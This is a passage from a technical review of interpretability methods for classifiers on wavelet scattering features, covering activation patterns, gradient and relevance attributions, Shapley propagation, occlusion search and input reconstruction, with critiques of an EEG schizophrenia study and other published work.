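The softmax ambiguity remains, because adding v to the weights changes each class's score and therefore its pattern. A user therefore has to apply the formula to differences between classes. Three classes give two such differences, for instance bell minus cylinder and funnel minus cylinder. Their outputs are usually correlated, so the formula must include their full covariance matrix Σ_y instead of a single variance. It becomes A = ΣWΣ_y⁻¹, where each column of W contains the weights for one difference.

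Weber's maps show weights rather than patterns, but patterns would take little computation. The pattern for one output requires only the covariance of each of the 1,078 features with that output. It doesn't require the full covariance matrix of the features, which would be unreliable if estimated from 300 signals.

Neuroscientists regularly use patterns. In *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on classifying brain recordings, the patterns show information about what a person is seeing near the back of the head at 100 milliseconds and towards the sides at 300 milliseconds. This is the order in which the brain processes visual input, and it is harder to see in the raw weights. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the formula to a classifier whose features are connections between brain regions. Like scattering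 coefficients, these features are themselves computed.

### What a pattern leaves out

Although a pattern describes the data better than the weights do, it is a less accurate description of the classifier. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out that the pattern depends on the weights only through the predictions. Two classifiers that make the same predictions on the training data therefore have the same pattern, even if they compute those predictions differently.

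For the two identical features, the weights (3, 0) and (0, 3) give the same predictions and the same pattern, (1/3, 1/3). If the sensor behind the second feature fails, only the first classifier keeps working. Only the weights show this difference. Users need the weights to find out what would change the score, and the pattern to find out which features carry the class signal.

The 2016 tutorial warns that when a classifier performs poorly, its weights are probably far from the best ones and its patterns should be interpreted with caution. Each entry in a pattern still refers to a coefficient, so a large entry for the path (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz) would show that this coefficient rises with the score, but not which waveform makes it rise.

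*Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* mentions the more cautious alternative of interpreting only a model's accuracy, not its weights. For a scattering classifier, this could mean training one model on first-order coefficients and another on both orders. If the second model is clearly more accurate on new signals, the second-order coefficients add useful information, regardless of which coefficients the lasso selects.

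### Patterns for nonlinear models

The formula assumes one set of weights for all inputs. Tangent-space models of brain signals meet this condition even though their features are nonlinear. They compute the covariance matrix between electrodes, take its matrix logarithm and apply a linear classifier to the entries. A pattern for these features is a symmetric matrix, and every symmetric matrix is the logarithm of some covariance matrix. A user can therefore add the pattern to the average features and convert the result back into covariances. Scattering coefficients don't allow this, because adding a pattern to them can give values that no signal produces.

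When the classifier itself is nonlinear, its weights have to be local. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal for this case. It starts from an existing explanation method, such as LIME, which perturbs one input many times and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. PatternLocal then takes training examples near that input and measures how each feature varies with the linear model's output. This gives an activation pattern for that neighbourhood. A small constant added to the variance keeps the estimate stable.

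Their worked example has three features, built from two independent signals and a disturbance:

x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the best classifier uses the product (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. The gradient of this product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). At a point with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, this is (1, 2, 1), so the disturbance seems as important as the first feature. Multiplying the gradient by the covariance matrix of the data gives (1, 2, 0), in which the disturbance has no weight.

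This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very small round neighbourhood, the data spread about equally in every direction, so the local covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity and the pattern is nearly the same as the weights. The neighbourhood has to be large enough to show how the noise in different features is related, but small enough for a linear model to fit.

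Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which small block shapes determine the class and smoothed background noise makes some pixels useful only for cancelling noise. PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods they tried and marked fewer irrelevant pixels. They note that PatternNet and PatternAttribution, earlier extensions of activation patterns to deep networks, have shown weaknesses on similar tests.

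If a linear classifier on scattering features is explained only in terms of those features, PatternLocal is unnecessary because the original formula applies exactly. PatternLocal becomes relevant when the classifier is nonlinear.

### Schizophrenia and second-order coefficients

In *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification*, Tawhid, Rafe and colleagues (2026) used scattering paths to look for signs of schizophrenia in EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. The public dataset they used contains resting recordings of 84 adolescents, 45 with schizophrenia and 39 without, from 16 electrodes at 128 samples per second. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 45 Hz and cut the recordings into overlapping two-second segments, of which 4,650 remained after they removed artefacts.

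The transform uses Morlet wavelets, with eight per octave in the first filter bank and one per octave in the second, and averages over one second. It has 176 paths: one of order zero, 46 of order one and 129 of order two. With two output positions and 16 electrodes, each segment has 176 × 2 × 16 = 5,632 features.

Tawhid and colleagues left out one person at a time, trained on the other 83, and classified the person left out by a vote across their segments, so that a classifier could not score well by recognising people it had already seen. A random forest using all the features classified 76 of the 84 people correctly (90.48%), 43 of the 45 patients and 33 of the 39 controls. A support vector machine using only features that differed significantly between the groups classified 67 correctly (79.76%). Even that figure may be too high, because the significance tests appear to have included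 the person left out.

The biological conclusions come mainly from those tests. Tawhid and colleagues averaged each feature over each person's segments, then compared the two groups, correcting for the number of tests. This is close to computing an activation pattern. It compares class averages directly, so noise cancellation cannot distort the result. Of the 1,255 significant features, 78.5% are second-order, and the researchers conclude that schizophrenia appears mainly in how the strength of brain rhythms varies over time rather than in their average strength.

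But 129 of the 176 paths (73.3%) are already second-order. The table compares the orders, with counts of significant features calculated from the published percentages.

| Order | Features tested | Significant | Share of that order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 32 | 0 | 0% |
| One | 1,472 | about 270 | 18.3% |
| Two | 4,128 | about 985 | 23.9% |

A second-order feature was somewhat more likely to be significant than a first-order one, but the difference is far smaller than the 78.5% to 21.5% split suggests. It is also hard to judge how reliable the difference is, because many of the features overlap and so are not independent evidence.

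A more serious problem is that 1,253 of the 1,255 significant features are lower in the patients. If a recording is 10% weaker overall, its scattering coefficients are 10% smaller at every order, even when the rhythms vary in the same way. Dividing each second-order coefficient by its first-order coefficient would remove this effect, but Tawhid and colleagues describe no such step. They did standardize each feature before classification, but this shifts and scales everyone's values by the same amounts, so differences between people remain. Lower amplitude in the patients could therefore explain much of the result without any change in modulation.

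A uniform drop in amplitude would not explain why the average reduction was 16.05% at the back of the head but only 2.65% at the sides, or why none of the significant features were in the slow delta and theta bands. A drop limited to the fast gamma rhythm at some electrodes would still lower the first-order coefficients in that band and every second-order coefficient whose path starts there. The study reports that 57.9% of the significant features are in the gamma band, but this figure also depends on the number of paths. Fast bands have more second-order paths for each first-order one because a fast first wavelet leaves room for more slow second wavelets.

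Tawhid and colleagues also describe second-order coefficients as measures of cross-frequency coupling, in which a slow brain rhythm controls the strength of a fast one. But the second wavelet filters the envelope of the fast rhythm, not the slow rhythm. If gamma activity gets stronger and weaker six times a second, the coefficient at 6 Hz is large whether or not the recording contains a 6 Hz rhythm. Demonstrating coupling would require comparing the envelope with the slow rhythm.

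The random forest's explanation doesn't support the emphasis on second-order features either. Tawhid and colleagues used SHAP values to measure how much each feature influenced the forest's predictions, and the five most influential features are all first-order. Three of the five come from electrodes at the sides of the head, the region the study describes as relatively spared. Across electrodes, the SHAP ranking correlates only moderately with the ranking by group differences (correlation 0.429, p = 0.097).

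This does not show that the first order matters more. When many features contain similar information, a forest can divide the influence among them, so none ranks highly on its own. There are more second-order coefficients, so this may lower their rankings more. Adding up the SHAP values for each order would be a fairer comparison, and training the forest on first-order features alone would be even more direct.

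The accuracy is good evidence that these recordings contain information distinguishing the two groups. The claim that this information lies in modulation needs support from the ratios of second-order to first-order coefficients. As Tawhid and colleagues acknowledge, medication could also explain part of the difference, because antipsychotic drugs can change gamma activity.

### Are fixed features interpretable by design?

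Some researchers consider a scattering classifier interpretable without further analysis. Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* for a linear classifier on scattering features that detects solar panels in aerial photographs. They argue that because the filters are fixed, "we can know precisely what information they extract", and each feature corresponds to a known scale, location and orientation. In aerial photographs, a scale is also a distance on the ground, which a user can compare with the size of a solar panel or a pool.

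They used the classifier to study why a convolutional network fails on photographs from a new source. Both models were trained on Google images and tested on images from IGN, the French mapping agency. The F1 score combines the share of panels a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

| Model | F1 on Google images | F1 on IGN images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.46 |
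| Scattering with linear classifier | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Random guessing | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the scattering classifier relies on clean details about two pixels wide, which transfer well between sources but don't separate panels from other objects very reliably. The steady score fits this, but a classifier that has learned very little would also score about the same everywhere, and knowing exactly what its features measure would then be of limited use. The published error rates are also doubtful, because the scattering classifier's true positive rate (0.89) and false negative rate (0.48) on the Google images should add up to 1 but don't.

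Zhang and colleagues define interpretability more strictly in their paper on textures. They call a network generically interpretable if its architecture follows a known algorithm, whatever its parameter values, and specifically interpretable if the actual values correspond to identifiable parts of an algorithm. A scattering transform is specifically interpretable because each filter is a wavelet with a known scale and orientation.

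They also give a reason why scattering features should suit textures. They treat a texture image, such as one of gravel or woven cloth, as a random sample from a process whose statistics are the same everywhere. Under this assumption, averaging a scattering path over a large enough image estimates one statistic of the process. If the classes differ in that statistic, the path describes the property that separates them, and the exact shape and position of each pebble don't matter.

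Real images don't fit this model perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues also let the filters change during training, with an optional penalty for moving away from the original wavelets. To check whether the trained filters were still wavelets, they measured how far the sum of each filter's values was from zero and how closely the best-fitting Morlet wavelet matched the filter. They also measured how much the fitted orientation, frequency and bandwidth had changed, and with a strong penalty these changes were close to zero. Filters that started from random values ended up unlike wavelets.

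Staying close to the original wavelets reduces accuracy somewhat. For three of the four image collections, the table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after training on all the available data.

| Collection | Fixed scattering | Adjusted, strong penalty | Adjusted, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 35.42 | 40.80 | 43.25 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.10 | 91.98 | 94.45 |
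| MINC-2500 (materials) | 40.57 | 50.03 | 57.19 |

The adjusted network can also combine information across channels, which the fixed transform never does. A feature may then depend on several sequences of filters instead of a single path, even if each filter still looks like a wavelet.

These tests concern the filters, not the weights of the linear classifier on top. Even a user who understands the features well can misread that classifier in the same three ways as Weber's. Saito and Weber also disagree with the idea of interpretability by design on this point because, in their view, knowing the path does not show what in the original signal led to the classification.

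The two positions partly concern different tasks. A path and a carefully interpreted weight may be enough to tell a user whether a classifier depends on fine or coarse texture, but a user who wants to design a sonar pulse, as Saito and Weber do, needs an explanation that identifies a part of the echo. Even in the much simpler Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task, where we know both filters on the path (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz) exactly, the cylinder's negative weight on that path could reflect the shape of another class or a correction for noise.

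## Tracing one decision back to the input

The modulus is much less of an obstacle to explaining one signal's score than to explaining the classifier as a whole. While computing the score, the program computes the filtered signal, including the signs or phases that the modulus then discards. It can use them to work out how each sample affects that signal's score.

A gradient measures how much the score would change if one sample changed slightly, while a decomposition divides the score among the samples. The two differ in most nonlinear classifiers, but they are exactly related for a linear classifier on unprocessed scattering coefficients.

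### The gradient of a scattering coefficient

For a real wavelet ψ and a sampled signal x, the filtered signal u and the first-order coefficient at output position i are

u(l) = Σⱼ ψ(l − j) xⱼ

S₁(i) = Σₗ φ(i − l) |u(l)|

Raising sample xⱼ by a small amount h changes u(l) by ψ(l − j)h. The absolute value |u(l)| changes by the same amount if u(l) is positive and by the opposite amount if it is negative. Adding up these changes gives the gradient:

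∂S₁(i)/∂xⱼ = Σₗ φ(i − l) · sgn(u(l)) · ψ(l − j)

The factor ψ(l − j) measures how strongly sample j affects the filtered signal u(l). The sign of u(l) determines whether increasing u(l) raises or lowers the coefficient. It does not depend on the size of u(l), so a weak response counts as much as a strong one. The factor φ(i − l) gives more weight to positions near the output position i. For a complex wavelet, the real part of ψ(l − j) times the conjugate of u(l)/|u(l)| replaces the sign and ψ(l − j). The derivative does not exist where u(l) is zero, and Weber sets the sign to zero there.

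Weber computed these gradients with Mexican-hat wavelets for several test signals. When the input is a pure tone of 31.25 Hz, the gradient is close to zero for wavelets far from that frequency. For wavelets closer to it, the gradient oscillates at the tone's frequency and is strongest near the output position. This follows from the formula, because the signs of a filtered tone form a square wave with the same period, and the wavelet passes only the part of that square wave in its band.

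For a single spike, the gradient for wavelets up to about 3 Hz is the wavelet itself. From about 5 Hz, fainter copies appear around it. Weber attributes them to the averaging, since a copy of the wavelet anywhere under the window would raise the coefficient, and the window is at least half its full height across about a third of the signal. Rounding errors may also contribute, because the response of a narrow wavelet far from the spike is so small that they could determine its sign, and the formula gives that sign full weight.

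The gradient at a box-shaped pulse, such as a noiseless cylinder, resembles the one at a spike, but above about 15 Hz it stays strong across the whole box. The bumps signal, a row of sharp peaks, gives a much sparser gradient. Above about 10 Hz, this gradient has a small copy of the wavelet at each peak. At lower frequencies the copies merge, until at 1.3 Hz one wavelet covers all the peaks. The size of each copy depends on its distance from the output position, not on the height of the peak, as expected from a formula that contains only signs.

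The same argument, applied twice, gives the gradient of a second-order coefficient. Let u₁ be the signal after the first wavelet and u₂ the result of filtering |u₁| with the second:

∂S₂(i)/∂xⱼ = Σₗ φ(i − l) sgn(u₂(l)) Σₘ ψ₂(l − m) sgn(u₁(m)) ψ₁(m − j)

On the path (99.6 Hz, 1.1 Hz), the gradients at the spike, the tone, the box and white noise all look alike, with rapid oscillations under a slow envelope. The envelope has three lobes, the middle one largest, roughly matching the absolute value of the second wavelet, and it narrows as λ₂ rises. The gradient at the bumps signal shows the same envelope only where there are peaks. The most efficient way to raise such a coefficient is therefore to add copies of the first wavelet whose strength follows the second wavelet, which fits the description of these paths as modulation.

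The gradients are less helpful on other paths. Weber found them difficult to interpret when λ₂ is above λ₁. At the box, the central peak is positive on the path (1.1 Hz, 1.1 Hz) but negative on the other low-frequency paths that have one, which Weber calls puzzling.

### When the contributions add up to the score

The gradient of a class score is the weighted sum of the coefficients' gradients. If gⱼ is its entry for input sample xⱼ, that sample's contribution is xⱼgⱼ. For scattering coefficients, the sum of these contributions can be given exactly.

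If a signal becomes c times as large, with c positive, so does every scattering coefficient:

S(cx) = c S(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives, for each coefficient,

Σⱼ xⱼ ∂S_p(x)/∂xⱼ = S_p(x)

This holds for every order and for both real and complex wavelets. Multiplying by the weights and adding up the coefficients gives

Σⱼ xⱼgⱼ = β · S(x) = score − α

The contributions account for the whole score except the intercept α, which is the score the classifier gives to silence. To compare two classes, a user can compute contributions from the difference between their weight vectors.

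The identity also simplifies *integrated gradients*, a common explanation method. This method averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. If the baseline is silence, every point between them is a quieter copy of the input, with the same signs or phases and therefore the same gradient. Integrated gradients then gives exactly the gradient times the input, so no averaging is needed.

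Contributions can add up to the exact score without dividing it sensibly among the inputs. For example, with the single feature |x₁ − x₂| and a weight of 3, the input (2, 0) has contributions (6, 0), while (7, 5) has contributions (21, −15). Both pairs add up to the correct score of 6. Adding 5 to both coordinates of the first input gives the second, which changes both contributions even though the feature's value stays the same.

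Because the baseline is silence, a silent sample also always contributes zero. In the Cylinder-Bell-Funnel task, the classifier learned to identify a bell mostly by the lack of a spike at the front. The quiet stretch there gets almost no credit, because the intercept already includes the advantage of being quiet at the front.

Processing the features before classification can break the identity. Suppose the classifier uses logarithms, with score α + Σ w_p log S_p(x). The chain rule divides each gradient by its coefficient, so the contributions add up to

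Σ_p w_p · S_p(x)/S_p(x) = Σ_p w_p

With two features weighted 2 and −1, the contributions add up to 1 for every recording, whatever its score. If the classifier divides the coefficients by their norm, as Weber's does, loudness doesn't affect the score, and the contributions add up to zero.

| Features | Effect of doubling the signal | Total of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Raw coefficients | Each one doubles | Score minus intercept |
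| Logarithms | Each one grows by log 2 | Sum of the weights |
| Coefficients divided by their norm | None | 0 |

The ratio of a second-order to a first-order coefficient behaves like the last row if the denominator has no added constant. The gradients are still correct in all these cases, but they don't divide up the score.

Weber shows that normalization can make a gradient look strange. Before normalization, the gradient of an order-zero coefficient is the averaging window, whatever the signal. Because normalization fixes the total, the gradient of the coefficient at a spike's position becomes zero or negative everywhere.

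Integrating from silence doesn't solve this problem, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and normalizing a zero vector means dividing by zero. Decomposing these scores requires a different baseline or a different rule.

### Relevance propagation through hand-built features

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the last step of ROCKET-LRP, uses such a rule. It works backwards from the score, dividing the relevance of each value among the values that produced it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) sets out the method for both neural networks and bags of visual words.

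For visual words, tracing a decision back to the pixels takes three steps. The first divides the classifier's score among the features and spreads the intercept evenly over them. With a linear classifier, each feature gets its weight times its value, plus its share of the intercept. The second step divides each feature's share of the score, called its relevance, among the image patches in proportion to what they added to the feature, or equally if no patch added anything. The third spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so the resulting map cannot be sharper than the patches.

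The relevance must add up to the same total after every step, but a rule can meet this requirement and still give misleading results. If two features contribute 5 and −2 to a score of 3, a rule could divide the 3 in proportion to absolute size, as 2.14 and 0.86. The total is right, but the second feature seems to support the class. Bach and colleagues therefore also want the sign of the relevance to show whether a feature counted for or against the class. Their basic rule gives each input the share z/Σz, where z is its signed contribution to the sum.

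Applied to a first-order scattering coefficient with weight w, this rule first gives the filtered sample at l the relevance w φ(i − l)|u(l)|. Input sample j supplied the fraction ψ(l − j)xⱼ/u(l) of that filtered sample, so it receives

w φ(i − l) · sgn(u(l)) · ψ(l − j)xⱼ

Summing this over l gives exactly the gradient times the input. The basic form of relevance propagation is therefore equivalent to the gradient-times-input method on raw scattering coefficients.

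With log features the two differ. Relevance propagation can pass the whole contribution w log S back to the samples, so the total remains the score minus the intercept. But log S is zero when S = 1, and S depends on the units of the recording. If the recording is in units ten times smaller, every contribution changes by w log 10. The map then changes even if the intercept is adjusted to keep the predictions the same.

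Bach and colleagues also describe a version that uses a baseline, which is a nearby input with a score of zero and so lies on the decision boundary. Multiplying the gradient at the baseline by the difference between the two inputs approximately explains why the original input falls on one side of the boundary. The gradient at the original input may point in a completely different direction. The explanation depends on which boundary point the program finds.

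### A horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag

The best-known result of relevance propagation on hand-built features comes from a classifier that used Fisher vectors of image patches. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, first had to change the propagation rule because patches can contribute both positive and negative amounts to a Fisher feature. When these nearly cancel, the patches' shares of the relevance become very large. They tried adding a constant ε to the size of the denominator, and also tried using absolute contributions. The table shows the effect on a feature with relevance 1 and two patches that contribute 5 and −4.9.

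| Rule | First patch | Second patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50 | −49 | 1 |
| With ε = 1 | 4.55 | −4.45 | 0.09 |
| Absolute contributions | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 |

Adding the constant ε keeps the shares from becoming too large, but most of the relevance is lost. Using absolute values preserves the total at the expense of the signs. Bach and colleagues chose the constant, with ε = 100, because altering the regions that this rule ranked highest lowered the score fastest. Their maps show which regions matter more than others, but the values in them do not sum to the score.

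The comparison of the Fisher classifier with a deep neural network used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. The performance measure is average precision, in percent, which is high when a classifier ranks images containing the object above the rest.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network | Main evidence for the Fisher classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | A copyright tag in the bottom-left corner |
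| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | The water below the boat |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | The texture of the wool, and grass |

The two classifiers perform almost equally well on horses, so the test results did not reveal a problem. A list of weights would not have helped much either, because the index of a Fisher feature does not include a position in the image. The map highlighted one corner of the picture, which led the researchers to the tag.

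For the neural network, most of the relevance was on the animals and boats themselves. Bach and colleagues attribute this to the network's depth and its training on many classes. However, the network had been trained on other images before they fine-tuned it on the 2012 edition of the collection, whereas the Fisher classifier was trained on the 2007 edition. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training data.

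Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they directly show how the tag affects the prediction.

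Only about a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, so it cannot be the classifier's only clue. To find the others, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the relevance maps of all the horse pictures. The maps fell into four groups, with the relevance on a horse and rider, on a tag in an upright picture, on a tag in a wide picture, or on hurdles and other riding equipment. The same analysis showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. They had missed this when they looked through the maps by hand.

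Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. They have also looked for it in other kinds of data. In *What is relevant in a text document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017) traced a document's topic back to individual words for both a bag-of-words classifier and a neural network. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) investigates the effect in clinical speech recordings, where systematic checks are still rare.

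Other work tries to remove the misleading clue. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) assigns relevance to each pattern in a dictionary and maps the patterns onto the pixels. It then removes the patterns that overlap most with a watermark from the training data and retrains the model. The experiment supplies the watermark's exact location so that methods can be compared fairly, but a user would normally have to find it first. Relevance on a conspicuous mark also does not prove that the classifier uses it. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that salience drives explanations more than usefulness for the task does.

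### Passing Shapley values from stage to stage

Gradients don't help when the classifier on top of the features is a random forest, because its output changes in steps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The EEG study of schizophrenia used such a forest on scattering coefficients and explained it with SHAP values, which attribute its output to the coefficients but not to the EEG signal. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) describes a way to carry such values back through earlier stages.

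The method compares the input with a baseline input. Suppose coefficient p differs between the two by ΔS_p, and the classifier's explanation credits it with R_p. The feature stage has its own explanation, which attributes a part cⱼₚ of ΔS_p to sample j. The sample's total credit is then

Rⱼ = Σ_p R_p · cⱼₚ/ΔS_p

If ΔS_p is zero, the rule sets the quotient to zero. The parts cⱼₚ add up to ΔS_p, so all of each coefficient's credit goes to the samples, and the samples' credits add up to the difference between the two scores. Each stage can use any method whose parts add up in this way.

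Splitting the calculation into stages makes it fast, but it only approximates the Shapley values for the whole pipeline. Both the approximation and the exact values are easy to calculate for the feature |x₁ − x₂| with weight 3. The table gives the explanations for the input (2, 0), whose score is 6. The stage-by-stage method multiplies each sample's effect on x₁ − x₂ by the ratio of the change in |x₁ − x₂| to the change in x₁ − x₂.

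| Baseline | Baseline score | Stage by stage | Exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (0, 1) | 3 | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

The first two baselines have the same feature value and the same score, but they lead to different explanations. With (0, 0), the first sample gets all the credit because the second has not changed. With (1, 1), the first sample has risen and the second has fallen, so they share the credit. In the last row, x₁ − x₂ changes sign between the baseline and the input, and the approximation differs from the exact values.

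Chen and colleagues recommend calculating the credits for each of many baselines and averaging the results. Using the average input as a single baseline gives the same credits only for a linear model. If the recordings have unrelated timing, their average would be close to silence and unlike any actual recording.

In their experiments, the choice of baseline changed which inputs received credit. When they explained an image classifier with an all-black baseline, black pixels received little credit even where they clearly belonged to the object. With 1,000 random training images as baselines, dark pixels received much more. They also explained a model's prediction of mortality risk for a 74-year-old man. With the general population as the baseline, his age and sex were important. With other older men as the baseline, his sex had no effect, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered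 more.

Cylinders and funnels would be natural baselines for a bell. Those signals often have activity where the bell is still quiet, so the quiet stretch could receive credit for the bell's score. Chen and colleagues found something similar with a neural network whose features fed a set of decision trees. The empty centre of a handwritten zero counted in favour of classifying it as a zero.

Using ordinary recordings as baselines also removes the difficulty with log features. The credit of a coefficient becomes w_p log(S_p(x)/S_p(b)), where b is the baseline, so the units cancel.

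Chen and colleagues warn that the method lacks some guarantees. In particular, two pipelines that compute the same function in different ways may get different explanations. They consider it suitable for debugging and for finding leads to investigate, and prefer exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

### Attribution to wavelet coefficients of the input

A map over samples shows where the evidence is, but not whether it consists of fine detail or broad shapes. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2024) adds this information with the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM), which needs no scattering path and works with any classifier that has a gradient.

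WAM writes the input x as a sum of wavelets with coefficients z. This transform is linear and exactly invertible. WAM then calculates how the score changes with each coefficient. If the wavelets are orthonormal, meaning that each has unit length and any two have zero inner product, the result is the wavelet transform of the ordinary gradient. It contains the same information as the gradient, sorted by scale and location.

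The products of each coefficient and its gradient add up to the same total as the products of each sample and its gradient, because the transform is linear. For a linear classifier on raw scattering coefficients, that total is again the score minus the intercept.

Raw gradients can fluctuate sharply, so Kasmi and colleagues propose two ways to stabilize them. One averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, which highlights the important locations within each scale. The other applies integrated gradients with all wavelet coefficients at zero as the baseline, which shows the relative importance of the scales. The contributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the scores of the input and the baseline. Kasmi and colleagues say this requires a smooth wavelet, which excludes the Haar wavelet, a simple step function. That condition seems unnecessary, since the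 reconstructed signal is a linear function of the coefficients even when the wavelet has jumps.

In one demonstration, a classifier still recognised a recording of a crow after white noise as strong as the original sound was added. Sound rebuilt from the most important coefficients contained the key parts of the call without most of the noise. When the importance of each scale was averaged over 1,000 photographs, networks trained against deliberately misleading inputs relied more on coarse scales than an ordinary network did. But coarse scales tend to matter more even in a network with random weights, so a scale's importance is more informative when compared between networks than on its own.

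The choice of wavelet affects how a user describes the result, because the evidence appears as sharp edges with a Haar wavelet and as texture with a smoother Daubechies wavelet. Kasmi and colleagues advise relying only on the importance of a scale at a location, which does not depend on this choice. The importance of a single coefficient may also be unstable because, as Weber notes, shifting a signal by one sample can completely change its coefficients in an orthogonal wavelet transform.

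WAM does not replace the path. For the 1,000 Hz tone with an 8 Hz tremolo, WAM would place the evidence in the bands around 1,000 Hz. The path (1,000 Hz, 8 Hz) also gives the tremolo rate.

### Hiding parts of the input

The most general approach is to hide part of the input and see how the score changes. This needs neither gradients nor paths, and it works with logarithms, normalization and decision trees. But hiding each 8 × 8 square of an 8,192 × 8,192 pixel image in turn would take more than a million runs of the classifier.

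*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) reduces this number with a method called WaFR. It divides the image into 16 squares and hides them one at a time. It keeps the squares whose removal changes the score by more than a quarter of the largest change, splits each into four and repeats. If no more than k squares need splitting at each of ℓ levels, the search takes at most 17 + 4kℓ runs. For the 8,192-pixel image, with eight levels and two squares to split at each, the limit is 81. WaFR then hides random combinations of regions 127 times and fits a sparse linear model to the scores to rank the parts of the image that the search left undivided.

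WaFR needed a median of 176 runs on microscope slides with up to 5.5 billion pixels. On one slide reported in detail, it took 458 runs, while its nearest competitor in locating tumours took 27,968. Grad-CAM, a method that reads the network's internal values and gradients, located the tumours better than WaFR, so WaFR's main advantage is that it does not need this access.

WaFR fills each hidden region from a baseline image, a very coarse version of the original in which each cell of a 16 × 16 grid has its average colour. Compared with a plain grey baseline, this put more of the positive relevance inside the boxes around known defects in industrial photographs and reduced the average search length from 143 runs to 98. However, evidence in the average colour stays visible in the hidden region.

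For a time series, the equivalent would be to replace a stretch of the signal with its average. A Cylinder-Bell-Funnel signal is short enough that no search is needed. Hiding each stretch of eight samples in turn takes 16 runs, plus one for the original. But flattening a stretch can create a new jump at each end, and wavelets respond to jumps, so part of the change in the score may come from the replacement rather than from the loss of the original samples.

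Danese and colleagues point out that their search can also miss evidence that occurs more than once. If a slide contains two tumours and either is enough for a high score, hiding one barely changes the score, so the search may never examine either closely.

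## Reconstructing inputs from their features

A relevance map shows where the evidence for a decision lies in an input, but a classifier can only use evidence that its features preserve. A user can find out what they preserve by trying to rebuild the input from its features alone. If two visibly different inputs have the same features, no classifier built on those features can tell them apart.

Reconstruction shows what information the transform preserves, but not what the classifier uses, because it does not involve the learned weights. A perfect reconstruction of a horse picture from PASCAL VOC would show the horse, the rider and the copyright tag equally clearly, whether or not the classifier uses the tag.

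### Matching the features of a given input

The basic method looks for an input y whose features are as close as possible to those of the original input x:

minimize ‖S(y) − S(x)‖² over y

The program computes S(x) once and uses nothing else from x. It starts with random noise as y, computes S(y), and works out how the mismatch would change with each sample of y:

∂/∂yⱼ ‖S(y) − S(x)‖² = 2 Σ_p (S_p(y) − S_p(x)) · ∂S_p(y)/∂yⱼ

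The last factor is the gradient of a scattering coefficient, computed with the signs or phases of y because the program no longer has those of x. The program changes y slightly in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and repeats this until the mismatch stops falling. Silence would be a bad starting point because every filtered sample would be zero, so the coefficients of order one and above would give the search no direction.

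The starting point can determine the result. In the two-sample example, suppose x = (2, 0) and the only feature is |x₁ − x₂|. The search then moves the samples apart by equal amounts until they differ by 2. If |x₁| and |x₂| are also features, the search recovers x up to its overall sign.

| Features to match | Result from (0.1, 0) | Result from (0, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the difference only | (1.05, −0.95) | (−0.95, 1.05) |
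| Size of the difference and of each sample | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

With real scattering features, the search can also get stuck at a poor match, and no theorem guarantees it will find a good one. It therefore helps to measure both the error between the features and the error between the inputs. If the features match but the inputs differ, the transform has lost the difference. If the features do not match, the search has failed, and the result is weak evidence about the transform.

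Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, measured both errors on a colour photograph of 256 × 256 pixels. They ran 200 steps of a standard optimizer and added no preference for natural-looking images, because it had not improved the results. They varied the scale J, which sets the width of the averaging window at about 2^J pixels. With eight orientations, the number of coefficients per pixel follows from a formula that Angles and Mallat (2018), in *Generative networks as inverse problems with Scattering transforms*, use to predict when the transform is invertible:

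(1 + 8J + 32J(J − 1)) / 4^J

| J | Window (pixels) | Coefficients per pixel | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.06 | Good |
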